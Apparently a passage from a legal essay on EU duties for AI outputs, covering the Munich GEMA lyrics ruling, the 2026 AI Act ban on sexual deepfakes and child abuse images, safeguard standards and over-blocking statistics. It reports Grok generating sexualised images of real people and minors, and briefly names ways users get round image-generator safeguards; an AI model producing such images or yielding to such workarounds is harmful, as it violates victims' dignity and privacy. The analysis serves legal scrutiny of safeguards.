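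The Court has not yet ruled. Cornelißen reported in November 2026 that the judges had begun deliberating, with no date for the judgment. Szpunar describes some of his views on the training questions as provisional. Eleonora Rosati, whose work the opinion cites, told Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) that Szpunar warns against drawing overly broad conclusions from it. One reason for caution is that the case concerns only the press publishers' right. The 2001 directive also gives authors rights of reproduction and making available, so the Court's answer will probably influence ordinary copyright cases. However, authors' works have their own test of originality.

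### Nine song lyrics in Munich

The main judgment on copying by a chatbot applied ordinary copyright law to a model that repeated its training data. GEMA, the German society that manages music rights, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. The court ruled on 11 November 2025 (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). It granted GEMA an injunction, damages and information about the infringements, but rejected a claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong source or author.

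Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. According to DW, OpenAI argued that the model does not store particular texts but reflects in its parameters what it has learned from all its training data. OpenAI also argued that answers appear only in response to prompts, so any responsibility for them lay more with users than with the company. The court considered it implausible that a model would produce such long and complex texts by coincidence.

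The prompts were simple, and the answers repeated large parts of the lyrics almost word for word. Some answers also contained invented passages, but according to Conventus Law, the court found that the originals were still recognisable. By contrast, much of Gemini's dolphin answer was invented, and it apparently borrowed little of the article's wording. A provider cannot rely on a few errors to make a copy lawful, but a mostly invented answer may not be a copy.

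According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court held OpenAI responsible rather than the user because OpenAI selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and operated the models. OpenAI was also responsible for the models' architecture and for the memorisation. The models generated the specific content of the answers, and the user contributed little more than the request for a particular song.

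IRIS Legal Observations reports that the court accepted that control can pass to a user who "provoked" the output, but found that simple prompts did not do so. The available summaries do not define provocation. It could plausibly cover a user who pastes in half of a song and pushes the model to continue, or who uses a trick to get around a refusal. The provider would then remain responsible for what ordinary users can get by asking, but not for what determined users extract.

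The injunction prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics in its answers or in its models, on pain of a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment. (Whether a trained model is a copy is a separate question, which matters most for open weights.) A filter can easily check answers against nine texts. A court had also examined the lyrics, so the order resembles the one the Court of Justice allowed in the Facebook case. But GEMA represents many more songwriters, and the reasoning behind the injunction applies equally to their lyrics. To avoid further lawsuits, a provider would need licences, a model that had not memorised the lyrics, or a filter with a much longer list.

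The judgment was not yet final when The Decoder published *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, and OpenAI could appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

### Do precautions protect the provider?

Under Szpunar's approach, a provider with credible and effective measures is not responsible for an occasional infringing answer, unless infringement is inherent in its business model. The Munich court treated the provider itself as the infringer, and there is no exception for careful providers in the summaries of its judgment. A filter that stopped 99 of every 100 infringing answers might therefore be enough under Szpunar's approach, but under the Munich court's, the answer it missed would still infringe if it came from a simple prompt. The filter would still make a lawsuit less likely.

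The facts can partly explain the difference. OpenAI chose the lyrics and trained a model that could reproduce them, so its responsibility began before any user asked a question. Gemini retrieved Like Company's article through a search, in response to a request that named the site. But the provider in Szpunar's analysis also designs the system that writes the answer, so a test that the Court developed for uploads by third parties seems a poor fit. The Munich court gives the more natural answer to the question of who acts.

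Szpunar's test has an advantage for lawful users. A provider liable for every mistake has a reason to refuse any request that mentions a song, even a question about its date or meaning, while a provider that knows reasonable precautions are enough can let doubtful answers through. This advantage depends on courts saying which precautions are reasonable, which neither the Court in *YouTube and Cyando* nor Szpunar has done in any detail.

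### From overfitting to Measure 1.4

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, especially with rightholders' objections to text and data mining. The article does not mention outputs, but the code of practice does. Independent experts drafted the code, and providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

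The second draft, of December 2024, included an overfitting commitment meant to keep systems built on the models from generating infringing copies of works in the training data. The third draft, of March 2025, replaced "overfitting" with "memorisation" and "best efforts" with "reasonable efforts". It addressed models that memorised training content to the extent that they repeatedly produced infringing outputs.

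The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Under Measure 1.4 of its copyright chapter, signatories commit to implementing "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from generating outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for models under free and open-source licences, warn users about them in the documentation. The measure applies whether the signatory builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company.

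The drafts targeted overfitting or memorisation as a cause of infringing output, while the final text targets the output itself. This change makes the output filter that De Cock feared a more obvious way to comply, but does not require one. Safeguards during training would also count if they worked. The word "proportionate" also gives smaller developers some flexibility.

Measure 1.4 covers only content from the training data. It addresses situations like the one in GEMA, but not an answer that closely follows an article the chatbot has just fetched, unless that article was also in the training data. The problem in Like Company therefore remains a matter for copyright law.

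By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's copyright duty. Signing does not prevent rightholders from suing under copyright law, as GEMA did. Because most large developers have promised to follow Measure 1.4, a court might well treat it as evidence of what a diligent operator does. The measure could then affect companies that never signed, but no court has said so.

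### Private answers and parodies

De Cock's objections to output filters concerned the privacy of answers and the difficulty of recognising parody.

Rightholders have a good reply to the privacy argument: the right of reproduction, unlike the right to make a work available to the public, applies even to copies that are not public. The 2001 directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". An exception sometimes allows people to make copies for private use, but it helps a chatbot provider only if the user makes the copy. The Munich court held that OpenAI did. If higher courts agree, the privacy argument will be much weaker.

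De Cock's argument is weak even for the right of making available. A thousand users who ask for the same lyrics each receive a private answer, but together they look much like a public. Szpunar's requirement that an article be systematically recognisable accounts for this because it depends on the pattern of answers rather than a single chat. De Cock's argument fits better when one user extracts a rare answer, which would remain private.

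According to Szpunar, publishers also complain that chatbots take their articles without permission or payment and that the summaries can replace the articles. A summary can do that even if only one person sees it, because that person would otherwise have visited the site. The evidence for the size of the loss is weaker. Stockholm University reports an international survey by a federation of rights organisations in which more than nine in ten respondents agreed that generative AI had already reduced their earnings. But the federation surveyed its own members, who have an interest in the answer, and the result does not separate the effect of chatbots' answers from that of training.

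De Cock's objection about parody is stronger, but no case has tested it so far. Nobody asked Gemini for a parody of the dolphin article, and GEMA's prompts produced the lyrics themselves. A filter that stopped only long, nearly verbatim passages would have blocked the Munich answers and allowed most parodies. A prompt can also show the user's purpose more clearly than an upload does, because a user who wants a parody usually has to ask for one. Filtering becomes harder as the legal test moves away from exact copying. If a recognisable form of expression is enough for infringement, a filter has to catch close paraphrases, and it could then block parodies too, because a good parody is meant to be recognisable.

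## Which harmful outputs must AI providers already prevent?

The risk of copyright liability pushes AI providers towards filters. EU legislation goes further for sexual images of real people and of children. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate such images, and the provider of a general image generator can comply only by having safeguards that work well enough. Two older sets of duties, one for developers of the most capable models and one for the largest online platforms and search engines, address other harms less precisely.

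Some of these duties require a result. Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, for example, requires that lawful uploads not be blocked. Others require only reasonable efforts, and still others mainly require a company to assess a risk, decide how to reduce it and keep a record for the regulator.

### From Grok to the ban

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands of nude images, including some of minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. This estimate includes images of people in underwear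 or swimwear as well as nude images.

In January 2026, X blocked Grok from undressing real people, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry under the GDPR in February. Neither authority can apply the new ban to that winter's events because it did not yet exist. The Commission's announcement on the ban's first day concerned other companies and did not mention X.

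EU lawmakers were then negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant mainly to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act. In March 2026, the Council and the Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions. The Council's version covered non-consensual sexual or intimate content and child sexual abuse material. The Parliament's version targeted "nudifier" systems but exempted those with effective safety measures.

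*Addition to the AI Act*, a brief by Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the planned ban in April but warned that, if badly drafted, it could apply to legitimate uses. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May that relaxed the rules for industry while adding the ban, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026). The Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M* (Stanciuc, 2026).

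The final text is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026. It covers both kinds of material, as the Council wanted. It also keeps the Parliament's idea that safeguards can make a system lawful, but builds it into the definition of the ban. A general image generator breaches the ban only if it lacks adequate safeguards, so an authority should have to establish that they are missing before it can fine the provider. This last point is an inference from the structure of the text, and no court has considered it.

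### What the ban covers

The new Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the generation or manipulation itself, so agreeing to pose for a nude photograph does not cover an AI-generated one.

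Under Recital 12, intimate parts include the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and realism depends on whether the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, not on whether the scene is plausible. A lifelike nude picture of the singer on the moon would be covered, even if the body looked nothing like the singer's own, but a cartoon or a physically impossible body would not be.

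The ban also does not cover realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of the Grok pictures that led to the ban showed people in bikinis. The ban would cover those that exposed the buttocks, but not an ordinary bikini picture, however humiliating. The person shown would have to rely on other law, such as data protection or the right to one's image.

Under Article 5(1b), the ban on manipulation also does not cover edits to an existing intimate picture that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity. Recital 12 gives as examples changing the background, adding a heading and adjusting the brightness. Virtual clothes fitting is lawful if it exposes no intimate parts, and so are medical simulations with the patient's consent. In exceptional cases, such as an emergency, doctors may use such systems for a patient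 who cannot consent.

Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 directive. The definitions do not require an identifiable child, so material depicting a wholly invented child is covered. The child's consent is irrelevant, and the exception for minor edits does not apply. The only exception, known as a "without right" defence, is for activities that national law permits. According to Recital 13, these include police work and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

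### Two routes to liability for providers

Both bans prohibit placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. For providers, Article 5(1a) limits the bans to two situations.

The first is that generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, including in advertisements and instructions. An app advertised for undressing people in photographs therefore breaches the ban as soon as it is on the EU market. Safeguards cannot make such an app lawful, and a sentence in its terms telling users to obtain consent is unlikely to help.

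Consent can make the purpose lawful, for example if an app lets adult performers create intimate pictures of themselves. Under Recital 12, the provider should distribute such an app in a way that lets it collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A tick box would prove little, since anyone can upload someone else's photograph. The provider would probably have to check that the user is the person in the picture, much as Russmedia would have had to check its advertisers.

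The second situation covers systems made for other purposes, including general image generators and chatbots that edit photographs. An authority would have to establish that:

- the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- a user can obtain it without significant technical modification of the system, a condition that matters most for open weights;
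- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

"Reproducible" probably excludes a picture that appears once and cannot be obtained again. It would not exclude a trick that works one time in ten, because a user can repeat the request. After the Grok episode, a provider whose system can edit photographs of people and draw naked bodies will also struggle to argue that combining the two was unforeseeable. For most such systems, the case will therefore depend on the safeguards.

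The ban allows providers to develop systems technically able to generate such material (Recital 12), so they do not have to remove nudity from the training data if other measures work.

### How good the safeguards must be

The examples in Recital 12 include all the main methods of stopping harmful images: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, checks on prompts, content classification and filtering, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and procedures for handling reports. None is compulsory, so a hosted service could in theory comply through training alone. But refusal training does not always work, and a provider that relied on it without an output filter would probably struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

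The safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, so a small developer may do less than a large one if the risk is also smaller. They must also be adequate, meaning that they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material in each specific case. A provider therefore needs test results, not just a policy. The standard will rise over time, so a filter that matches the state of the art in December 2026 may be outdated a year later.

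Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital sets a lower standard, a sufficient reduction in likelihood. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The two are compatible if "reliably" means that the safeguards work consistently, not that they never fail. The phrase "in each specific case" is harder to reconcile with the recital, but it more plausibly refers to each system than to each request, because the rest of the sentence concerns what is reasonable for the system in question. If it referred to each request, every failure would count against the provider, who would come close to having to guarantee that the material is never generated.

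Providers must also anticipate attempts to get around the safeguards. Recital 12 includes circumvention that is reasonably foreseeable and requires no significant technical modification. For an image generator, this would cover a user who calls the picture a medical illustration or asks for the clothes to become transparent. When a new workaround is reported, the provider has a separate duty to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and the way the provider released it.

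A provider that keeps control over its system, for instance by offering it through a website, might also have to track misuse. Recital 12 mentions methods for following and reporting misuse in full compliance with privacy law. This could require the provider to keep records of suspicious requests rather than only filter and delete them.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, its guidelines on how the bans apply are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers had to comply from 2 December 2026 without final guidance. The draft supplements the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Such guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the law, but they do not bind the Court. The two tests in Recital 12 are therefore the most authoritative account so far of what counts as adequate.

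The second route thus requires reasonable efforts rather than guaranteed success, but authorities will judge those efforts largely by how well they work.

### Who may not use such systems

The rule for deployers is narrower. Under Article 5(1a)(b), a deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material, including by getting around the safeguards of a lawful system. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary advertisements does not breach the ban, and neither does one who gets a nude picture by accident.

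The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo probably does not breach the Act, although the app's provider does. Stanciuc, by contrast, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. Recital 15 leaves room for criminal law, but a 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise sexually explicit deepfakes only if the creator also makes them accessible to the public and serious harm is likely. National law may go further.

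The provider's safeguards matter more because the ban on use does not reach everyone. They have to stop the picture whoever asks for it. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that a private user needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait photograph, and that the first few pictures are free.

### Fines and enforcement

A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, while the limit for a start-up with a turnover of €1 million would be €70,000. The businesses most likely to run a dedicated undressing app are often small, so orders to withdraw the app may matter more to them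 than fines.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The new regulation generally makes the AI Office responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. That should cover Grok on X and ChatGPT. Most standalone undressing apps fall to national authorities. The Brussels Times reports that 81 Members of the European Parliament raised concerns in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. According to the European Commission, people can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

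Websites outside the EU are a further obstacle. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 Members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, 46 of them women, or about one in six female members. The 50 include members whose names appeared only in search results or on pages advertising undressing tools. They found manipulated images online for eight members, all women.

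The auditors concluded that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, while the strictest EU duties apply to the largest platforms. They completed the audit before the ban applied, so it does not show whether the ban works, but it suggests that compliance by well-known image generators will remove only part of the problem. They want the ban to also cover sites that direct users to undressing tools and the misuse of open-weight models.

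### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

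None of these duties refers to a particular output. Article 55 applies to the model, whereas the new ban applies to the finished system that people use. Article 55 also lets the provider decide how to reduce a risk, so blocking answers is one option among several.

The safety and security chapter of the code of practice adds detail for companies that signed it, including xAI. It names four risks that signatories must always consider:

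- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of human control over the model.

A signatory sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept, tests the model against them, and reports the results to the AI Office. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards or hold back the model. These safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and monitoring or filtering its inputs and outputs. A provider whose model could help someone produce a dangerous virus will in practice need refusals and often an output filter, although no provision requires one.

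The duty is therefore mainly to follow a documented process, and providers must also reduce the risks it identifies. The code also has limited legal effect. Recital 41 of the European Union's 2026 regulation states that following a code does not create a presumption that a provider complies with the Act, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate.

### Risk mitigation by the largest platforms

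Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and harm to minors. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, with particular attention to the effect on fundamental rights. Independent auditors check their compliance each year under Article 37, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

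For a chatbot built into such a service, these duties can lead to output filters. Before adding an image editor, a network like X has to consider whether people will use it to digitally undress others, and then choose measures that reduce the risk, such as filtering requests, restricting the feature to certain photographs or delaying its launch. The Act leaves the choice of measures to the network. Under recital 32 of the 2026 regulation, this risk assessment is the first point of entry for examining such AI systems, but the AI Office keeps its power to act against breaches of the AI Act.

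These articles also apply to companies that distribute undressing apps without making them. On 2 December, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed the risk of such apps spreading through their services, and what they had done about it. The requests do not accuse the companies of a breach. App stores can remove an app even when national authorities cannot in practice reach its provider, so applying the articles to distributors usefully supplements the ban.

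### When one picture gets through

Suppose a user finds an unreported trick and gets one realistic nude picture of the singer from a general image generator that normally refuses such requests. Whether anyone has breached a duty depends on which duty applies.

| Duty | What it requires | Does the picture show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban, system intended for prohibited material | A result: the provider must not offer the system | No, because this generator has a different purpose |
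| AI Act ban, other systems | Reasonable efforts, judged by how well they work | Probably not, unless the trick was foreseeable or the provider fails to respond once it knows |
| AI Act ban, deployers | A result: the deployer must not use a system for this purpose | Yes, if the user was acting professionally and the singer had not consented |
| Article 55 of the AI Act | A documented process and mitigation of systemic risks | No, since one picture is not a systemic risk |
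| Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act | A documented process and reasonable, effective mitigation | No, although many such pictures could show that the measures were inadequate |

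## Would a duty to block harmful outputs pass the Article 17 test?

The AI Act's ban on sexual images lets the provider of a general image generator choose its safeguards, but most providers will need an output filter to meet the standard. A provider that contests a fine could argue that the ban breaches the Charter. The closest precedent would be the Polish judgment, in which the Court upheld the filtering that Article 17 of the Copyright Directive requires. Soon after the judgment, Quintais wrote that it remained to be seen whether the Court's reasoning extends to illegal content other than copyright infringements. No court has applied the judgment to generative AI, so any answer is an inference.

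Generated outputs differ from uploads in four ways that matter here. Most outputs go to one person, while an upload goes to the public. The provider's own system produces the output. No rightholder sends the provider a file to compare it with. The output also does not exist until a user asks for it, so nobody can report it beforehand.

### The lawmaker's responsibility and the wording of the law

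The Court held EU lawmakers responsible for filtering under Article 17 because large platforms had no other practical way to avoid liability. The same reasoning fits the AI Act's ban. Sergey Lagodinsky, who worked on the text as a member of the Parliament, said that platforms would have to use safeguards "including prompt-level filters" (Soares 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*). The Parliament and the Council denied responsibility in the Polish case, but they accepted it in Recital 14 of the 2026 regulation, where they call the bans "justified interferences" with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

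Lawmakers are responsible only for the blocking that the law causes. A provider that refuses every nude picture, including pictures of invented adults, goes further than the ban requires. It could defend the refusal as its own policy, which the Charter does not directly govern. But if it refuses such pictures only because it fears a fine for misjudging one of them, the refusal is a consequence of the law.

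The Court's reasoning about expression needs some adjustment for private answers, because it treated filtering as a restriction on an important means of spreading content online, and an answer that only one person sees is not spread. However, Article 11 of the Charter also protects the freedom to receive information. A law that stops a willing company from answering a lawful question interferes with that freedom, even if nobody else would have read the answer.

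The law must also define the scope of the restriction. The ban defines the prohibited material well, with rules on intimate parts, realism, identifiable people and consent. Its standard of effort, "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, is open-ended, but the Court accepted the "best efforts" standard in Article 17, which is also open-ended. A law that required providers to prevent "harmful content" and left them to define it would be much harder to defend, because the Court requires clear and precise rules, especially for automated blocking.

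### A stronger aim and a weaker guarantee

A ban on sexual images of real people and children protects more important interests than Article 17 does. Recital 14 of the 2026 regulation relies on human dignity, physical and mental integrity, the prohibition of degrading treatment, private life, equality between women and men, and the rights of the child. The Charter describes dignity as inviolable, while the Court noted in the Polish judgment that nothing in its case law made intellectual property inviolable (paragraph 92). These interests can justify a heavier restriction, though the law must still be carefully drafted.

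Necessity is also easier to show, because the milder system that Poland proposed, removal after a notice, hardly works for a generated picture. Nobody can report the picture until the user has it, and by then the provider can delete only its own copy.

A lawmaker could instead act when someone shares the picture, which would be the better rule for some outputs. If a user asks a chatbot to write an insulting lie about a neighbour, the text harms the neighbour only when somebody else reads it. Sexual images are different because lawmakers treat making them as abuse in itself (Recital 11), and possession of child sexual abuse material is already a crime under EU law.

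The Polish judgment helps least on the essence of free expression. On that point, the Court relied on the rule in Article 17(7) against blocking lawful uploads, and the AI Act contains no such rule for lawful requests. Recital 12 lists kinds of nude material that the ban does not affect, such as pictures of invented adults. This limits what an authority can demand, but it gives users no right they can enforce against a provider that blocks such material anyway.

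A court could rely on the narrowness of the ban instead. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe objected to duties to search for every kind of illegality, whereas a duty covering two defined categories of material leaves nearly all other material unaffected. This may be a sounder basis than the Court's own, since it does not depend on a promise that filters will make no mistakes. It would not justify a law that covered every unlawful output.

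### No reference file

Under Article 17, platforms have to block only works that rightholders have identified, and the Court counted this limit as a protection for users. The AI Act's ban applies even if no one has identified the content beforehand, so a filter has to recognise a type of image rather than match images against a list. Databases of known abuse images do not help much when the image is new.

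A provider can get some information about unlawful outputs from users, victims and courts. When a user uploads a photograph for editing, the photograph shows that a real person may be at risk. A victim's report can identify a trick that gets around the safeguards, and a court order can identify a particular statement. But the provider cannot use any of these to identify in advance which of millions of new requests are unlawful.

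It is less clear whether the Court's condition against independent assessment would apply to output filtering. In the Polish judgment, the condition followed from the clause in Article 17(8) that forbids general monitoring. The AI Act's ban has no such clause, and the monitoring ban in the Digital Services Act probably does not cover generated answers. A supporter of output filtering could add that the condition was never meant for companies that produce the content themselves. The Advocate General justified it on the ground that intermediaries lack the expertise and independence to judge the legality of what others post. Newspapers, by contrast, are already expected to judge the legality of their own articles.

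But the condition also rests on case law of the European Court of Human Rights. That court is not an EU court, but Article 11 of the Charter has the same meaning as Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which it applies. In *Delfi v. Estonia*, it accepted a duty to monitor readers' comments for plain incitement to hatred or violence. According to the Advocate General, its later rulings mean that no one can require such monitoring for content whose illegality depends on context. He concluded that an intermediary has to filter only content that a court has found illegal or that is manifestly illegal, and he did not limit this to copyright.

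Those cases also concerned other people's comments, so they do not settle the matter for AI providers. The newspaper comparison works when a chatbot generates an accusation that the user never made. It works less well when the user supplies the purpose and the subject, as with a request for a satirical sketch. A company that faces a large fine for failing to block an unlawful answer, but no penalty for blocking lawful ones, will block the doubtful ones. This risk to lawful users is the same whoever counts as the author, and it is a good reason for the Court to keep the condition in some form.

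### Four kinds of output

A duty to block child sexual abuse material is the most likely to pass the test. In a 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries, the Council of Europe asked states to obtain a court order before demanding that content be removed. It made an exception for content that is illegal "irrespective of context" and gave this material as the example. Police and people who test AI systems may have a lawful reason to generate it, but a customer of an ordinary image service does not, so the provider can block it without asking about the purpose. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), an updated directive also criminalises new technological offences in this area.

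Some judgment remains even here, mainly about age. An invented person has no date of birth to check, so the filter has to estimate age from appearance. It may wrongly block a picture of a slightly built nineteen-year-old or an anatomical drawing for a textbook on children's medicine. These are questions of fact that people can answer by looking, not legal questions of the kind that troubled the Court.

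Sexual images of real adults raise the opposite problem, because the law is clear but the picture does not show whether the person consented. The same picture is lawful with consent and unlawful without it, so better image recognition will not help. A filter would also have to decide whether the picture looks realistic and whether the person is real and identifiable. Under EU data protection law, a person can be identifiable from a name or location as well as a face.

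A lawmaker can avoid most of this with a presumption. The Advocate General accepted one for complete copies of a song, which a platform may block until the user proves a licence. A provider could also block every realistic nude picture of a real person unless someone has shown consent. Silvia Semenzin, a digital violence researcher quoted by Soares, argues from the victim's side that whoever creates or shares the images should have to prove consent. The presumption is reasonable because few people ask a general image generator for nude pictures of consenting acquaintances. But the Advocate General's version depended on a complaints procedure, and the ban does not create one.

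The presumption also works only because the ban defines intimate parts physically. Semenzin gives the example of AI images that show Muslim women without a hijab, which some of those women would experience as a serious violation. To block such pictures, a filter would need information about the woman's religion and how she dresses in public. A duty to block them might protect people whom the present ban leaves out, but it would make an independent assessment unavoidable.

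Whether a statement is defamatory depends on whether it is true, which a filter cannot determine from the wording alone. If a user asks a chatbot whether a mayor took bribes, the answer "yes" may seriously wrong the mayor or tell voters a fact they need to know. The filter would have to find out what happened, decide whether the answer states a fact or an opinion, and perhaps weigh the public interest in it. A general duty to block defamatory answers would therefore require providers to make the judgments a court makes in a defamation trial.

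Narrower duties could still pass. A chatbot that searches the web can compare its answer with the pages it found, as the Munich court noted about Google's overviews. This check catches invented accusations without requiring the provider to decide whether the pages are right. A court can also prohibit a particular statement, as in the Facebook case. Quintais warns that the idea of "equivalent" content, which the Court developed for text in that case, would need a much stricter reading for audiovisual content on platforms. The same caution would apply to an order against generated videos.

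The last group is harmful but lawful content, such as misleading health advice, glorified violence or a one-sided history of a war. The condition that a filter must distinguish lawful from unlawful content cannot sensibly be applied to this group, because everything in it is lawful and every block is wrongful in the Court's terms. The Article 17 model therefore cannot support a duty to block this content.

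Lawmakers can still restrict such content. They may restrict some lawful material for children, for example, and they could justify a rule against step-by-step instructions for growing a dangerous virus by the scale of the possible harm. But they would have to define the material and set the restriction in law. Without a definition, the provider decides both what counts as harmful and whether a given answer fits. The risk duties in the Digital Services Act and Article 55 of the AI Act avoid this problem only because they let providers choose their measures. The problem would return if an authority accepted no measure other than blocking lawful answers.

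### A filter in numbers

The condition that a filter must distinguish "adequately" is easier to judge with numbers. In this invented example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is unlawful. That makes 1,000 unlawful requests and 9,999,000 lawful ones. The filter catches 95% of the unlawful requests. One version wrongly blocks 1% of lawful requests, and a better version wrongly blocks only 0.01%.

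| Each day | 1% error rate | 0.01% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful requests stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Unlawful requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Lawful requests blocked | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that were lawful | 99% | 51% |

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of lawful requests blocks about 105 of them for every unlawful one, because unlawful requests are rare and 1% of nearly 10 million lawful requests is nearly 100,000. The better filter makes a hundred times fewer mistakes, but about half of what it blocks is still lawful.

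The word "adequately" leaves unclear which of these figures counts. The better filter wrongly blocks only a tiny share of all lawful requests, but about half of the requests it blocks are lawful. The Advocate General tolerated a "negligible number" of wrongful blocks and ruled out tools with a "significant" rate of them, without choosing between the two measures. A thousand lawful requests blocked each day, or 365,000 a year, is hard to call a negligible number.

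The overall error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Most people ask for help with things like emails or recipes, which do not trigger the filter. Suppose that only 100,000 of the lawful requests concern bodies or sex, from patients, artists and teachers among others, and that all 1,000 mistakes fall on them. Each of these requests then has a 1% chance of being wrongly refused, a hundred times the average. A court that wants to protect lawful users should look at the error rate for this group rather than for the whole service.

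The result depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 1 in 100 requests were unlawful, as might happen with a feature for editing photographs of people, the cruder filter would stop 95,000 unlawful requests and 99,000 lawful ones. The same filter might therefore be acceptable for that feature but not for a general chatbot. A duty to take measures that are reasonable for the specific system can allow for this difference, while a duty written for all generative AI would not.

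The seriousness of the harm should matter too. Most people would accept a thousand refused pictures a day to prevent 950 pictures of child abuse, but few would accept that many to prevent 950 rude remarks about politicians. Paragraph 86 does not mention seriousness, but the Court presented the test as part of a fair balance, which leaves room to consider it. A wrongful refusal may also harm a chatbot's user less than a blocked upload harms its author, because the user can often rephrase the request or use another tool. That argument loses its force if the law requires every provider to run a similar filter.

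The law also cannot require a filter that misses nothing. To catch the remaining 50 unlawful requests, the provider would have to make the filter stricter, which would block more lawful ones. The Advocate General concluded from human-rights case law that a democratic society cannot demand zero risk of infringement if that means blocking a significant amount of lawful content.

### Scanning private prompts

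The Polish judgment gives little guidance on privacy, because Poland relied only on freedom of expression and the platforms were checking uploads that users wanted the public to see. Chatbot users, by contrast, write about illnesses, marriages and quarrels at work. A duty to check their prompts has to satisfy the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection (Articles 7 and 8), even if it passes every step of the Article 17 test.

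The nearest EU dispute concerns private messages. In May 2022, the Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that would allow detection orders, which require a service to search its users' content for such material. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the original draft included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, on users' own devices. In April 2023, the Council's Legal Service warned that general access to the content of messages could compromise the essence of the right to privacy. The Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages, and the member states did the same after years of negotiation.

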